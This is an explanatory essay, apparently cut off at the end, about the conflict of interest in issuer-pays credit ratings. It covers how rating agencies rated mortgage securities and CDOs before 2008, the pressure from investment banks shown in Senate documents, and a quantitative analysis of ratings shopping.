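# Issuer-pays credit ratings and the conflict of interest when the evaluated party chooses its evaluator

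## What is a credit rating, and why does the issuer pay for it?

A credit rating is an opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other debt securities, as well as the companies, banks and governments that sell them. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. In most cases the issuer, meaning the seller of the bond, picks the agency and pays its fee, and the people who buy the bond read the grade for free. This "issuer-pays" arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the agency gets its income from the issuers whose debt it judges, and those issuers want high grades.

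This conflict of interest drew the most attention after 2008, when many top-rated mortgage securities failed. Economists and lawyers have argued since then about how much the issuer-pays arrangement contributed to the failures. Similar arrangements exist outside the bond market. Companies hire their own auditors, and some AI developers choose the outside firms that test their models.

### What the grade claims

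UK regulation defines a rating as "an opinion regarding the creditworthiness" of an entity or a debt, as quoted in the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, the British financial regulator. A rating does not guarantee repayment or assess whether a bond is a good purchase at its price.

The law review article *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009) describes the scale that S&P uses for long-term debt, which runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C, D, with a plus or minus for finer steps. One step, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. AAA means that the borrower's capacity to meet its commitments is "extremely strong". Every grade except D is a forecast; D means that the borrower has already missed a payment or filed for bankruptcy. The most important line on the scale falls between BBB- and BB+. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade,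 and those below are speculative grade, or "junk". Although BBB- and BB+ are only one notch apart, many investors are allowed to buy bonds rated BBB- but not those rated BB+.

A rating can forecast either the probability of default or the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the money the investor would lose in a default. Suppose one bond has a 2% chance of default and would lose 60% of its value, while another has a 3% chance and would lose 20%. The first bond is less likely to default, but its expected loss is higher, at 1.2% against 0.6%.

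Agencies treat either measure mainly as a ranking. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a think-tank paper defending issuer-pays, explains why. S&P ties its grades to the severity of the downturn a bond should survive, and a AAA bond should survive something like the Great Depression. But nobody can forecast how deep the next downturn will be, so Mandel thinks we can reasonably expect agencies to judge only relative risk within a sector. He then checks the 2006 ratings of securities built from mortgages and other debts, and finds that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over the following ten years.

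This test is rather weak, because a ranking stays in perfect order even if every grade in it is three notches too high. An investor who took AAA to mean "will survive a depression" is little helped by learning that AA did worse. By rating inflation, critics mean grades that are systematically higher than the risk warrants under the agency's own scale, and evidence about the order of the grades does not answer that complaint.

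### Who reads ratings

Few households buy bonds directly. In 2019, households and nonprofits directly held $937 billion of about $14 trillion in US corporate bonds, or less than 7%, by Mandel's count. Mutual funds, insurers and other institutions held most of the rest on other people's behalf. A fund manager uses ratings, alongside the fund's own analysis, to help judge bonds. Because the fund invests other people's money, its customers and regulators also use ratings to judge the fund. The fund's own analysis is of little help to them, because a fund has reason to make its portfolio look safer than it is.

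A few firms issue nearly all credit ratings. In the United States, the three largest agencies accounted for 94% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, according to a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), which oversees American securities markets. Their share in 2007 was 98.8%. S&P Global, one of the three, reports that it rated $4.9 trillion of new debt in 2024 and had more than a million ratings outstanding at the end of that year.

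### How the bill passed to the issuer

Rating agencies originally charged lenders and investors rather than issuers. In the mid-1800s, mercantile credit agencies sold businesses assessments of merchants who wanted credit from them. In 1909, John Moody founded the first company devoted to rating bonds and sold its ratings to investors. Investors continued to pay for about sixty years, until Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970 and S&P did the same in 1974. The issuer-pays model became dominant over that decade. According to Lynch, issuers provided 80 to 90 percent of American agencies' revenue by the late 2000s.

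Historians of the industry give several explanations for why issuers began to pay. The most familiar is that photocopiers let subscribers pass the ratings on to people who had not paid, which made investors less willing to subscribe. Bonds were also becoming more complicated, so the analysis became more expensive just as subscription income came under pressure.

This explanation is surely partly right, but subscription agencies did not disappear. Three of the ten agencies that the SEC recognized in 2008 (Egan-Jones, LACE Financial and Realpoint) still relied largely on subscribers, even though copying was far easier than in 1970. They were small, however, and Hamilton (2011), in *SEC report on credit rating agencies*, writes that two of the three remaining subscription agencies had begun to seek more business from issuers. Copying seems more likely to have limited how large a subscription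 agency could grow than to have made the subscription model unworkable.

Another explanation starts with the collapse of Penn Central, a major railroad company that defaulted on $82 million of debt during the 1970 recession. Investors had more or less assumed that large companies were safe, but they now began to demand that new bonds carry at least one rating. Issuers will pay for a rating if they need one to sell their bonds, and in Lynch's account the agencies noticed this and started to charge them.

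The remaining explanation is regulation, which accounts better for why the issuer-pays model lasted than for why it began. If the law lets banks and insurers buy only bonds with a certain grade, an issuer who wants to sell to them has to get that grade. This gave issuers a reason to keep buying ratings whether or not investors found them informative. But the dates fit poorly with regulation as the cause of the switch. American bank regulators had barred banks from buying speculative-grade bonds as early as 1936, yet subscribers went on paying for ratings for decades. The SEC first wrote ratings from recognized agencies into its own rules in 1975, when the switch was already under way.

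These explanations are compatible. Copying explains why the agencies wanted a new payer, and Penn Central's default explains why issuers were willing to pay. Because this happened to a handful of firms within a few years, it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The effect of the switch on ratings is easier to study, and economists have used the four-year gap between Moody's switch and S&P's to measure it.

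### Official recognition and the demand for high grades

A rule that refers to ratings has to specify whose ratings count. The SEC chose those of a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, but the term had no formal definition for three decades. An agency that wanted the status asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement against firms that relied on the agency's ratings. The SEC proposed a definition in 1997 but had not acted on it when it reopened the question in 2003. By the time of the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005), the staff had recognized nine agencies in all, and mergers had reduced them to five.

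The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the letters with a registration system. The Act let the SEC examine registered agencies and required them to disclose their conflicts of interest and the past performance of their ratings (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024. Each registers for particular classes of debt, and the SEC can refuse registration for a class. In August 2026, it declined to register Egan-Jones for asset-backed and government securities (Egan-Jones, 2026).

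The Act also forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's staff therefore warn that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves. This puts investors in an odd position, because the government decides whose ratings count under its rules but does not vouch for their quality.

Before 2008, financial regulation relied heavily on those opinions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*, the capital that banks had to hold against a portfolio of securities varied with the ratings, and thrifts (savings institutions) could not own bonds rated below investment grade. Congress later ordered federal agencies to remove such references from their rules, but ratings still help determine how much capital American insurers must hold. Private contracts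 also rely on ratings. Pension funds and mutual funds often work under guidelines that require ratings from specified agencies, and these guidelines have historically named the big three. Some bond indices admit only bonds that particular agencies have rated. Index funds, which buy whatever is in the index, grew from 21% of the assets in long-term US funds in 2011 to 43% in 2021.

Rules that depend on ratings change what some investors want from them. An investor who uses a rating to judge risk wants it to be accurate, because an inflated one would mislead him. An investor who needs a rating to satisfy a rule may want it to be high. Under the old rule, for example, a thrift could not buy a bond rated BB+, but if an agency wrongly rated the same bond BBB-, the purchase was legal. The common view that issuers want flattering ratings and investors want accurate ones is therefore true of only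 some investors.

### Four powers over the evaluator

An issuer can usually influence a rating agency with more than money, although the term "issuer-pays" refers only to payment. For example, a manufacturer that wants to borrow $500 million by selling ten-year bonds to the public holds all or part of four separate powers.

- Choosing the evaluator. The manufacturer decides which agencies to hire. It is not entirely free in this, since its buyers may work under guidelines that name certain agencies, and most of them, according to Mandel, want ratings from more than one.
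- Paying the evaluator. The manufacturer pays for the initial rating and for later monitoring. An estimate from 1999 that Lynch cites puts the typical fee at two to three hundredths of one percent of the amount borrowed, here $100,000 to $150,000. If the rating lowers the interest rate by even one hundredth of a percentage point, the manufacturer saves $50,000 a year and recovers the larger fee in three years.
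- Supplying the information. The manufacturer can give the agency budgets, cash-flow forecasts and advance notice of major events, much of it unavailable to the public. The agency therefore knows more than an outsider does, but part of what it knows is what the manufacturer chose to show it.
- Deciding whether the verdict is published. Here the two parties share the power. Once the manufacturer has ordered a public rating, the agency publishes the grade. But a manufacturer that learns an agency's likely grade in advance can decline to hire that agency, and investors then never see the grade.

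Other arrangements divide these powers differently. Agencies occasionally issue unsolicited ratings, for which the agency selects the issuer, pays for the work, uses public information and publishes the result. The issuer then has almost no influence over the agency. Under a subscription model, investors pay, though an agency that wants confidential forecasts still has to get them from the issuer. In a private rating, the grade goes only to the client and perhaps a few selected investors. KBRA, a medium-sized agency, delivers such ratings through a virtual data room. The client is sometimes the issuer and, increasingly often, an investor, who then chooses and pays the agency.

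A reform can therefore take one power from the issuer without changing the other three, and evidence about one power may be weak evidence about another. For example, if ratings become stricter after investors start to pay, the cause could be the change in who pays or the fact that the issuer no longer picks the agency.

### The case for letting the issuer pay

The best argument for issuer-pays is that ratings are expensive to produce and nearly free to copy. Suppose that rating a bond costs an agency $100,000, and that the rating is worth $10,000 to each of fifty funds. The rating is worth producing, because the funds together gain $500,000. But each fund can free-ride, saving its $10,000 by waiting for the grade to leak or by watching what the subscribers buy. If only eight funds subscribe, the agency collects $80,000, loses money, and may not rate the next bond. An issuer's fee avoids this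 problem because the agency has its money before anyone reads the grade and has no reason to keep the grade secret.

Open publication also lets journalists, academics and rival analysts examine a rating and compare it with what later happens to the bond, a benefit Mandel emphasizes. A household checking its life insurer's holdings can use the same grades as the insurer's own analysts, which it could not do if the grades were behind a subscription.

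Investors also have conflicts of interest. A fund about to buy a bond gains from a low grade, which means a higher yield. Once it owns the bond, it would rather the agency were slow to downgrade, so that its portfolio looks sound. The SEC's staff also describe an influential subscriber who has bet on a bond's price and stands to profit if the agency changes the grade. An agency funded by subscriptions may know what its largest customers hold.

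I find these points persuasive as far as they go, but they go less far than defenders of issuer-pays tend to suppose.

 

The free-rider problem is a reason for someone other than the reader to pay for a rating, but not for the issuer to choose the agency. Ratings would be just as free to read if the issuer paid an agency that someone else had picked. Mandel objects that an agency assigned work at random has little incentive to do it well. He may be right, but his objection is about who chooses the agency and is separate from the free-rider problem.

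## How did risky mortgages become triple-A securities?

The investment banks that sold mortgage securities before 2008 chose and paid the rating agency, supplied its information, and designed the securities it rated. If the agency's calculations did not support the rating a bank wanted, the bank could swap some of the loans, shrink one part of the deal or enlarge a reserve, and then ask again. This was easier than improving a manufacturer's rating, which requires the company to become a safer borrower or persuade the agency that it already is one.

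### From loans to tranches

Lenders made mortgages in order to sell them. An investment bank, called the arranger in this role, bought thousands of these loans and moved them into a shell company with no other business. The shell company sold bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, and paid the bondholders from the homeowners' monthly payments.

Arrangers divided the bonds backed by a pool of loans into tranches, which are slices with a fixed order for bearing losses. When homeowners default, the lowest tranche loses money first, and the tranche above it loses nothing until the lowest is gone. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest in return. Without this order, every bond would have an equal claim on the pool and be about as risky as the average loan. Arrangers often added other protections. They might include enough loans to bring in more than the deal owed its rated bondholders,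 with an unrated "equity" tranche at the bottom to absorb the first shortfall. They might also set aside slightly more for monthly expenses than the deal was likely to need.

The agency had to judge how large a cushion each tranche needed for its grade. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a US Senate subcommittee that obtained many of the agencies' internal documents, describes how analysts did this. An analyst fed a spreadsheet of the loans into a statistical model, which compared details such as credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the house's value with the record of past mortgages. The model then estimated how many loans would default and how much each default would cost. If the estimate implied that the top tranche needed a cushion of 30% of the pool's income, the other 70% could carry a AAA rating. Arrangers usually got AAA ratings on a larger share,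 80 to 95% of a deal backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, or by Alt-A loans, which had riskier features but went to borrowers with stronger credit.

A senior tranche is safer than the loans behind it because other investors have agreed to lose money first, so tranching is not in itself fraudulent. But it doesn't change the total loss on the loans, and whether the senior tranche deserves a AAA rating depends on how likely a large number of the loans are to default together.

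### When defaults come together

For example, a pool might hold 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a default might cost half of the loan. Forty defaults would then cost 20% of the pool. If the lower tranches make up 20% of the pool and absorb losses first, the senior tranche, which is the remaining 80%, loses money only if more than 40 loans default.

Suppose that defaults are independent, meaning that one homeowner's default doesn't change the chance that another will default. We should then expect about 10 defaults, with a standard deviation of 3. More than 40 defaults would be over ten standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. Under this assumption, the security would be safer than a AAA rating requires.

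Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a national fall in house prices, and that such a fall would raise each loan's chance of default to 50%. Without a fall, the chance is about 5.6%. Each loan's average chance of default is the same as before:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5.6% ≈ 10%

An analyst who examined the loans one at a time would find nothing different about them, but the senior tranche is far more likely to lose money. If prices fall, about 50 loans default, and the chance that more than 40 default is about 97%. If prices do not fall, that chance is still effectively zero. The senior tranche therefore loses money with a probability of 0.1 × 97%, or about 9.7%.

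The mortgages of the 2000s had a common cause of default, partly because of how lenders had designed them. Many subprime borrowers had loans with a low interest rate for the first two or three years, after which the monthly payment could double or even triple, according to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. Borrowers who could not afford the higher payment had to refinance or sell. This was fairly easy while house prices were rising, but a homeowner who owes more than the house is worth needs extra cash to do either. A national fall in prices would therefore push all of these borrowers toward default at the same time.

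The agencies had little data to learn this from. Their models relied on mortgage records from years when house prices mostly rose and the riskiest kinds of loan were rare. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002, and its analysts derived an equation that predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P considered this implausible and left the equation out of its model. The equation may well have summarized the data fairly, but borrowers in a rising market could refinance or sell before they defaulted, so even a large sample from those years contained little information about what would happen when prices fell.

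The agencies were not alone in missing the danger. In 2004 the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely, although it warned about heavily indebted borrowers. Many people at the time would have considered a 10% chance of a national fall rather pessimistic. But the fact that a crash seemed unlikely is a weaker defense for a rating agency than for an ordinary forecaster, because S&P's depression standard requires a AAA security to survive even an unlikely disaster.

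### Triple-A securities made from the lower tranches

Arrangers could sell AAA tranches easily but had more trouble selling the tranches below them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, this changed when securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) became major buyers of the lower tranches. The arranger of a CDO pooled lower tranches from many mortgage deals and divided the new pool into tranches. Much of the new pool could then be rated AAA, even though it consisted of tranches that had not earned that rating.

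Extending the example above shows why this was dangerous. Suppose the lower 20% of each pool consists of two equal tranches. The bottom tranche bears the losses from the first 20 defaults, and the middle tranche bears the losses from the next 20. A CDO then holds the middle tranches of 100 such pools, and its top tranche has a cushion of 40%.

| Security | Chance of a loss if defaults are independent | Chance of a loss if a national fall is possible | Share lost if prices fall |
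|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of one pool | effectively zero | 9.7% | about 6% |
| Middle tranche of one pool | 0.08% | about 10% | nearly all |
| Top tranche of the CDO | effectively zero | about 10% | nearly all |

The same event destroys nearly all of the 100 middle tranches, so the 40% cushion does little to protect the CDO's top tranche. Even an analyst who knew that each middle tranche had a 10% chance of failing would miss this danger if he treated them as independent. He would calculate that the top tranche had at most a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of loss. The economists Coval, Jurek and Stafford show more generally that agencies could have justified most of the high ratings only with extraordinary confidence in their estimates of default and correlation, and that a CDO magnifies any error in those estimates.

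Earlier CDOs held a mixture of assets, including credit-card debt and aircraft leases, and Moody's used a "diversity score" to adjust for the variety. By 2004 most CDOs contained mainly mortgage securities, according to Gary Witt, a former manager in Moody's CDO group. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) examines CDOs built from asset-backed securities. Home equity securities made up 54.7% of their assets, and about 75% of the CDOs were composed of mortgages from 2005 and 2006. A CDO might hold tranches from a hundred deals and still depend on whether people who borrowed in the same two years repaid their loans.

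The agencies did allow for some correlation. S&P's CDO model assumed that mortgage securities were somewhat more likely to fail together than corporate bonds were. Richard Gugliada, who had led S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that S&P set the correlation at 40 out of 100 for mortgage securities and 30 for corporate bonds. He thought in hindsight that the figure for mortgage securities should have been 80 or 90.

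Neither agency reanalyzed the mortgages in its CDO model. Analysts entered the ratings that the lower tranches already had. If the mortgage group had rated a tranche too highly, the CDO group relied on that rating when it rated a new security AAA.

### How a deal got its rating

The arranger first sent an agency its data on the loans and a proposed structure, including how many tranches it wanted rated investment grade. An analyst ran the model, checked whether the expected income would cover the promised payments, and reviewed the legal documents. Analysts and bankers often negotiated over how particular features would affect the ratings. The analyst then recommended a rating for each tranche to a committee of colleagues, who voted on it. The agency gave the result to the arranger, which could appeal, and published it only if the issuer accepted it. The process typically took several weeks.

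The commercial terms made it costly for an agency to disappoint an arranger. An agency earned most of its fee only if it rated the deal and the deal sold, so one that insisted on a larger cushion might do most of the work for little pay. A few large investment banks also arranged much of the business, so an agency that lost one deal over its criteria had to worry about losing the same bank's other deals that year. The business was also growing quickly. The annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

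Arrangers could also design a deal to get the ratings they wanted. The agencies published many of their criteria, and arrangers could run published models on a deal before they submitted it. Even small changes could save a lot of money. If investors in a $1 billion deal accept 5.5% interest on the AAA tranche but want 8% on the tranche below, an arranger that moves $20 million from the lower tranche to the AAA tranche saves $500,000 a year in interest.

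One way to do this is to look for loans whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose two borrowers have the same credit score, but the lender checked only one borrower's income. If the model doesn't distinguish between their loans, the arranger has reason to buy the unchecked one, which is cheaper. An error in the model that would be harmless in a random sample of loans becomes serious when arrangers fill their pools with the loans it affects. In a message the subcommittee obtained, a CDO trader passed on a similar theory, that arrangers had crammed deals with bad loans in late June 2006 to get the deals rated before S&P introduced a stricter model.

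However, the documents do not show that arrangers always knew how to get the ratings they wanted. A Morgan Stanley banker complained to Moody's in October 2006 that nobody had told the bank about changes it was later expected to follow, and issuers and investors complained that the models were a "black box". But an arranger with dozens of deals can learn from repeated attempts what an agency will accept, an opportunity that an investor who sees only the published grade doesn't have.

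### What the internal messages contain

Much of the evidence about pressure comes from emails that the Senate subcommittee obtained and published in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Bankers sometimes openly threatened to take their business to other agencies. In 2006 a UBS banker told an S&P manager that a tougher CDO model might put S&P's ratings five notches below Moody's, which would "kill" S&P's residential business. He added that UBS might have to use only Moody's and Fitch. The manager told a colleague that S&P had not meant to do anything that would make it lose a significant number of deals.

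Other messages show that a rival's looser criteria had the same effect without a threat. S&P lost a large Japanese mortgage deal in 2004 because it required a cushion at least 10% larger than Moody's did. One employee concluded that S&P could not win the deal back but had to address the difference now for the sake of future deals. In 2005 Frank Parisi, a director of mortgage research at S&P, wrote that S&P could have released a better model months earlier if it had not had to "massage" its subprime and Alt-A numbers "to preserve market share".

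Bankers also asked for exceptions, then cited them in later deals. Moody's analysts told one bank that certain fixes applied to a single deal only, but the bank later asked for the same treatment again. Richard Michalek, a Moody's lawyer with a reputation for making too many comments on deal documents, testified that several banks had also asked for someone else to work on their deals, and his superior confirmed it. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran Moody's derivatives group, admitted removing analysts from some banks' deals but said she did it to protect the analysts from abuse. When a senator asked whether she had ever banned the abusive banker instead, she could not recall doing so.

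In June 2007 Merrill Lynch came close to making Moody's fee depend on the rating. Moody's wanted a higher fee than usual for rating a complicated CDO called Belden Point. Merrill agreed, on the assumption that Moody's would work with it toward "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's rightly replied that its analysis "should be independent of any fee discussions", but the day before it had told Merrill that it would struggle to continue the rating process without agreement on the fee.

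The subcommittee's staff selected these messages from a large collection and chose the striking ones. A few dozen emails can prove that bankers applied pressure and that agencies sometimes gave in, but not what share of ratings changed as a result. Some of the emails also show analysts refusing a request, at least at first, and a banker who argues with an analyst may be right about the deal.

The last point makes it harder to judge the case of a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. In the spring of 2007, S&P's analysts complained that a UBS banker would not cooperate, and an S&P director predicted that such deals were unlikely to perform. In the model, one tranche missed its BBB rating by a hundredth of a percentage point, even without any stress tests. An analyst tried several ways to make it pass. A day later the team found and corrected a mistake that had made the model too harsh, and the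 deal passed.

The mistake may have been real. But analysts who look for errors only when a deal fails a test will find the errors that make ratings too low and miss many of those that make them too high. Ratings can drift upward this way without anyone acting dishonestly if a failed test leads to another week of work and a passed test lets the deal close.

### Too few analysts, and old ratings left alone

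The agencies did not hire enough people to keep up with the volume. Michalek told the investigators that Moody's CDO group had seven lawyers for 40 to 60 deals a year when he joined in 1999, and about 12 lawyers for more than 600 deals in 2006. The annual load per lawyer rose from roughly six to nine deals in 1999 to about fifty in 2006, and the deals had become more complicated. From 2002 to 2006, the number of CDO deals rose by 700% at Moody's and by more than 900% at S&P. Moody's chief executive, Ray McDaniel, acknowledged that the firm was short of staff and said it could not fill positions quickly enough. He also agreed that the firm was profitable at the time.

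Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said that S&P's analysts had developed better ways to predict defaults, but management would not pay to put them into use because S&P already rated about 92% of the deals and a better model would bring in no more revenue. If he is right, issuer-pays explains this commercial failure only in part, since an agency paid by subscribers might also decide against a better model if nearly all of them already bought its ratings. In his testimony, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), he attributed the agencies' failure to several factors, beginning with the SEC's lack of oversight.

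Both agencies tightened their models for subprime deals in 2006. S&P began to require 40% more protection beneath its investment-grade tranches, and Moody's about 30% more. In the example of the 100 loans, a 40% increase would raise the cushion from 20% of the pool to 28%. The senior tranche would then lose money only if more than 56 loans defaulted, and the chance of this would fall from 9.7% to about 1%. The change could therefore have reduced the risk substantially, though a 1% chance of loss is still high for a AAA security.

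But the agencies applied the new models only to new deals, not to securities they had already rated, although issuers paid annual fees to have those ratings monitored. Both agencies told the subcommittee that the loans' actual payment record was a better guide than a statistical model. This argument would be reasonable for ten-year-old loans, but many of these were less than a year old, and their borrowers had not yet faced higher payments or falling prices. In internal messages, S&P staff gave other reasons, mainly a shortage of employees and the worry that downgrading many securities at once would disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed in interviews that these were the real reasons.

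As a result, a triple-A security rated in early 2006 might have a much thinner cushion against losses than one rated that autumn, even if the two held similar loans. Investors who compared only the grades could not tell them apart.

The Inquiry Commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed the rating agencies, regulators, lenders and the banks' own risk managers. Four members dissented (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). Both official investigations established that the agencies had a conflict of interest and also used bad models. Neither could determine how accurate the ratings would have been if someone else had paid for them, and economists have since tried to estimate this statistically.

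### Downgrades, defaults and losses

In July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within a few days. Moody's downgraded almost 1,500 CDO securities in the last three months of the year. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or placed on watch for a possible downgrade more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the subcommittee staff report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Each agency had rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities from 2006 to 2007, and by 2010 they had cut many of the AAA ratings to junk. Another part of the report puts the share at the "vast majority".

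A downgrade is a change of opinion and does not mean that the investor has lost money. A bond is impaired when it misses a payment or when losses on the loans reduce the amount it will repay. The final loss is the amount still unpaid after every loan has been repaid or its house sold. If house prices fall in the example of the 100 loans, about 50 default and the pool loses 25% of its value. The lower tranches absorb 20%, and the senior tranche loses the remaining 5% out of its 80%, or about 6% of its value. S&P grades the probability of default, so it would be right to downgrade this bond to D, even though the investor would still get back 94 cents on the dollar. An investor in the top tranche of the CDO would get back almost nothing, but both bonds would count equally in a tally of downgraded AAA securities.

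Defaults also come much later than the trouble that causes them. A borrower has to stop paying, the lender has to foreclose, and the losses have to use up the lower tranches before a senior bond defaults. S&P reported that by mid-September 2007, two months after the mass downgrades began, only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had originally rated AAA had defaulted, against 1.09% of those it had rated BBB. These rates are in the right order and look reassuring, but they are also cumulative, so the good years before 2006 hide what was happening to the newest deals.

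Vertical, the CDO that passed S&P's model after the correction, shows how little the original ratings could mean for a 2007 deal. In April of that year S&P rated three of its nine tranches AAA, one AA, one A, and the other four between BBB and BB. Moody's, which had issued similar ratings, cut all but one to junk in October. S&P's ratings were still unchanged on November 1. The CDO went into liquidation in 2008, and by January 2010 S&P rated all nine tranches D.

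A downgrade alone was enough to cause some investors a loss. Those whose rules required investment-grade bonds had to sell when a rating fell below that grade, and the market for mortgage securities had collapsed soon after the first mass downgrades. They had to take whatever price they could get, even for a senior mortgage tranche on which an investor free to wait might eventually recover most of the money.

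## How can the choice among honest evaluators inflate the published verdict?

An issuer that learns several agencies' likely grades before it hires one can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies grade the same bond, and each is as likely to grade it slightly too high as slightly too low. If the issuer publishes only the higher grade, investors see the optimistic mistakes more often than the pessimistic ones. Economists call obtaining several verdicts, or indications of them, and using only the most favorable "ratings shopping". It differs from catering, in which an agency raises its own verdict to win or keep a client.

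### What the issuer publishes

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model in which shopping is the only source of inflation. An issuer wants to sell a security whose payoff is uncertain. Two agencies can each estimate the payoff, and their errors are independent and average zero. The issuer pays a fee to see an estimate in private and a further fee to publish it, and it can look at one agency's estimate before deciding whether to approach the other. Investors then bid for the security in an auction. They dislike risk, so if we leave out interest, the price is:

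price = expected payoff − (risk aversion × quantity sold × variance of the payoff)

Publishing a second estimate makes investors less uncertain, which raises the price. But if the second estimate is lower than the first, it also lowers the payoff they expect. The issuer has to weigh these effects against each other.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, investors initially expect a payoff of 10 with a variance of 0.5, and they discount the expected payoff for risk by 2.5 times the variance. Suppose each agency's error has a variance of 1, and the two estimates are 10.5 and 10. Investors give their initial belief twice the weight of one estimate because its variance is half as large. If they see only the 10.5, they expect (2 × 10 + 10.5) / 3 = 10.17, with a variance of one third, and pay 9.33. If they see both estimates, they expect slightly less but are more certain, and they pay 9.50.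 The increase exceeds the publication fee of 0.12 per unit, so the issuer publishes both.

Suppose the estimates are 11.5 and 9. Their average is the same as before, so publishing both still brings 9.50. But publishing only the 11.5 brings 9.67, so the issuer hides the 9. The issuer therefore tends to publish both estimates when the agencies roughly agree and only the higher one when they do not.

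This result depends on Skreta and Veldkamp's assumption that investors take each published rating at face value and do not correct for the possibility that the issuer hid another. They defend the assumption by supposing that securities become more complex without investors noticing. Investors would have learned how much to trust ratings when securities were simple and agencies mostly agreed, and even careful investors would need a long record of complex securities to discover the bias. This is fairly plausible for someone who bought a mortgage security in 2005, but less so for an investor today, after years of public argument about ratings shopping.

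### The best of several unbiased estimates

The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree and how many of them the issuer consults. Let s be the standard deviation of one agency's error, and suppose that the errors are normal and independent. The higher of two estimates equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, and the gap is 1.13s on average, so the higher estimate is too high by about 0.56s. (Skreta and Veldkamp's working paper gives this figure as s/π, or 0.32s, but the correct expression is s/√π.)

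For n agencies, the average error of the highest estimate is:

s × n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x. The factor n appears because any of the n estimates could be the highest, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others fall below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a more general formula that also covers the second highest estimate, the third highest and every other rank.

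Suppose, for illustration, that s is half a notch for a simple corporate bond and two notches for a complex mortgage security.

| Verdicts sought | Average inflation of the best | Simple security | Complex security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.28 notches | 1.13 notches |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.42 notches | 1.69 notches |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.77 notches | 3.08 notches |

The effect can be larger where a rule sets a minimum grade. Suppose a security deserves BB, two notches below investment grade, and each agency is honest and rounds its estimate to the nearest notch. If the security is simple, one agency has about a 0.1% chance of rating it investment grade, and an issuer that consults three has a 0.4% chance of finding at least one that does. If the security is complex, these chances are 23% and 54%.

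However, agencies often use similar data and methods, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is c, all the figures for inflation shrink by a factor of √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them. Shopping inflates ratings only through disagreement among agencies. If every agency underestimates the chance of a national fall in house prices, all their ratings are too high, but choosing among them adds nothing to this shared error. Shopping among honest agencies could therefore explain an extra notch or two, but it is a poor explanation for securities that fell from AAA to D.

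### Why complexity encourages shopping

In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and that upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. They argue that an explanation of the inflation has to include something that changed, and they propose complexity, which they define as the amount of noise in the agencies' estimates. If two agencies would almost always give a bond the same grade, the issuer has little to gain from choosing between them.

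Shopping does not always increase with complexity. In the numerical example, an issuer with typical estimates of a very simple security publishes only one, because a second would reduce investors' uncertainty too little to cover the fee. For a somewhat more complex security it publishes both, and for a still more complex one it publishes only the higher. The average bias grows with complexity, then disappears once the estimates are so noisy that issuers stop buying them. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found the strongest signs of shopping among complex corporate bonds.

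Ratings shopping can also give issuers a reason to make securities more complex. An issuer that has to publish every estimate prefers a simple security, because complexity makes the estimates noisier and investors pay less when they are uncertain. But an issuer that can hide the lower estimate may benefit from noise, since the higher of two widely scattered estimates is likely to be very high. Whether this benefit outweighs the lower price from uncertainty depends on the model's parameters. Arrangers of mortgage securities also had other reasons to build complicated deals, such as finding buyers for the lower tranches, so shopping is a possible motive, but the model doesn't show that it was an important one.

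### If investors know how many verdicts the issuer sought

An investor who knows that the issuer sought three verdicts and published the best can subtract 0.85s from the published verdict to get a rating that is right on average. This corrected rating is still less accurate than the average of all three verdicts, because it lacks the information in the two that the issuer hid. Its error has a variance of about 0.56s², compared with 0.33s² for the average.

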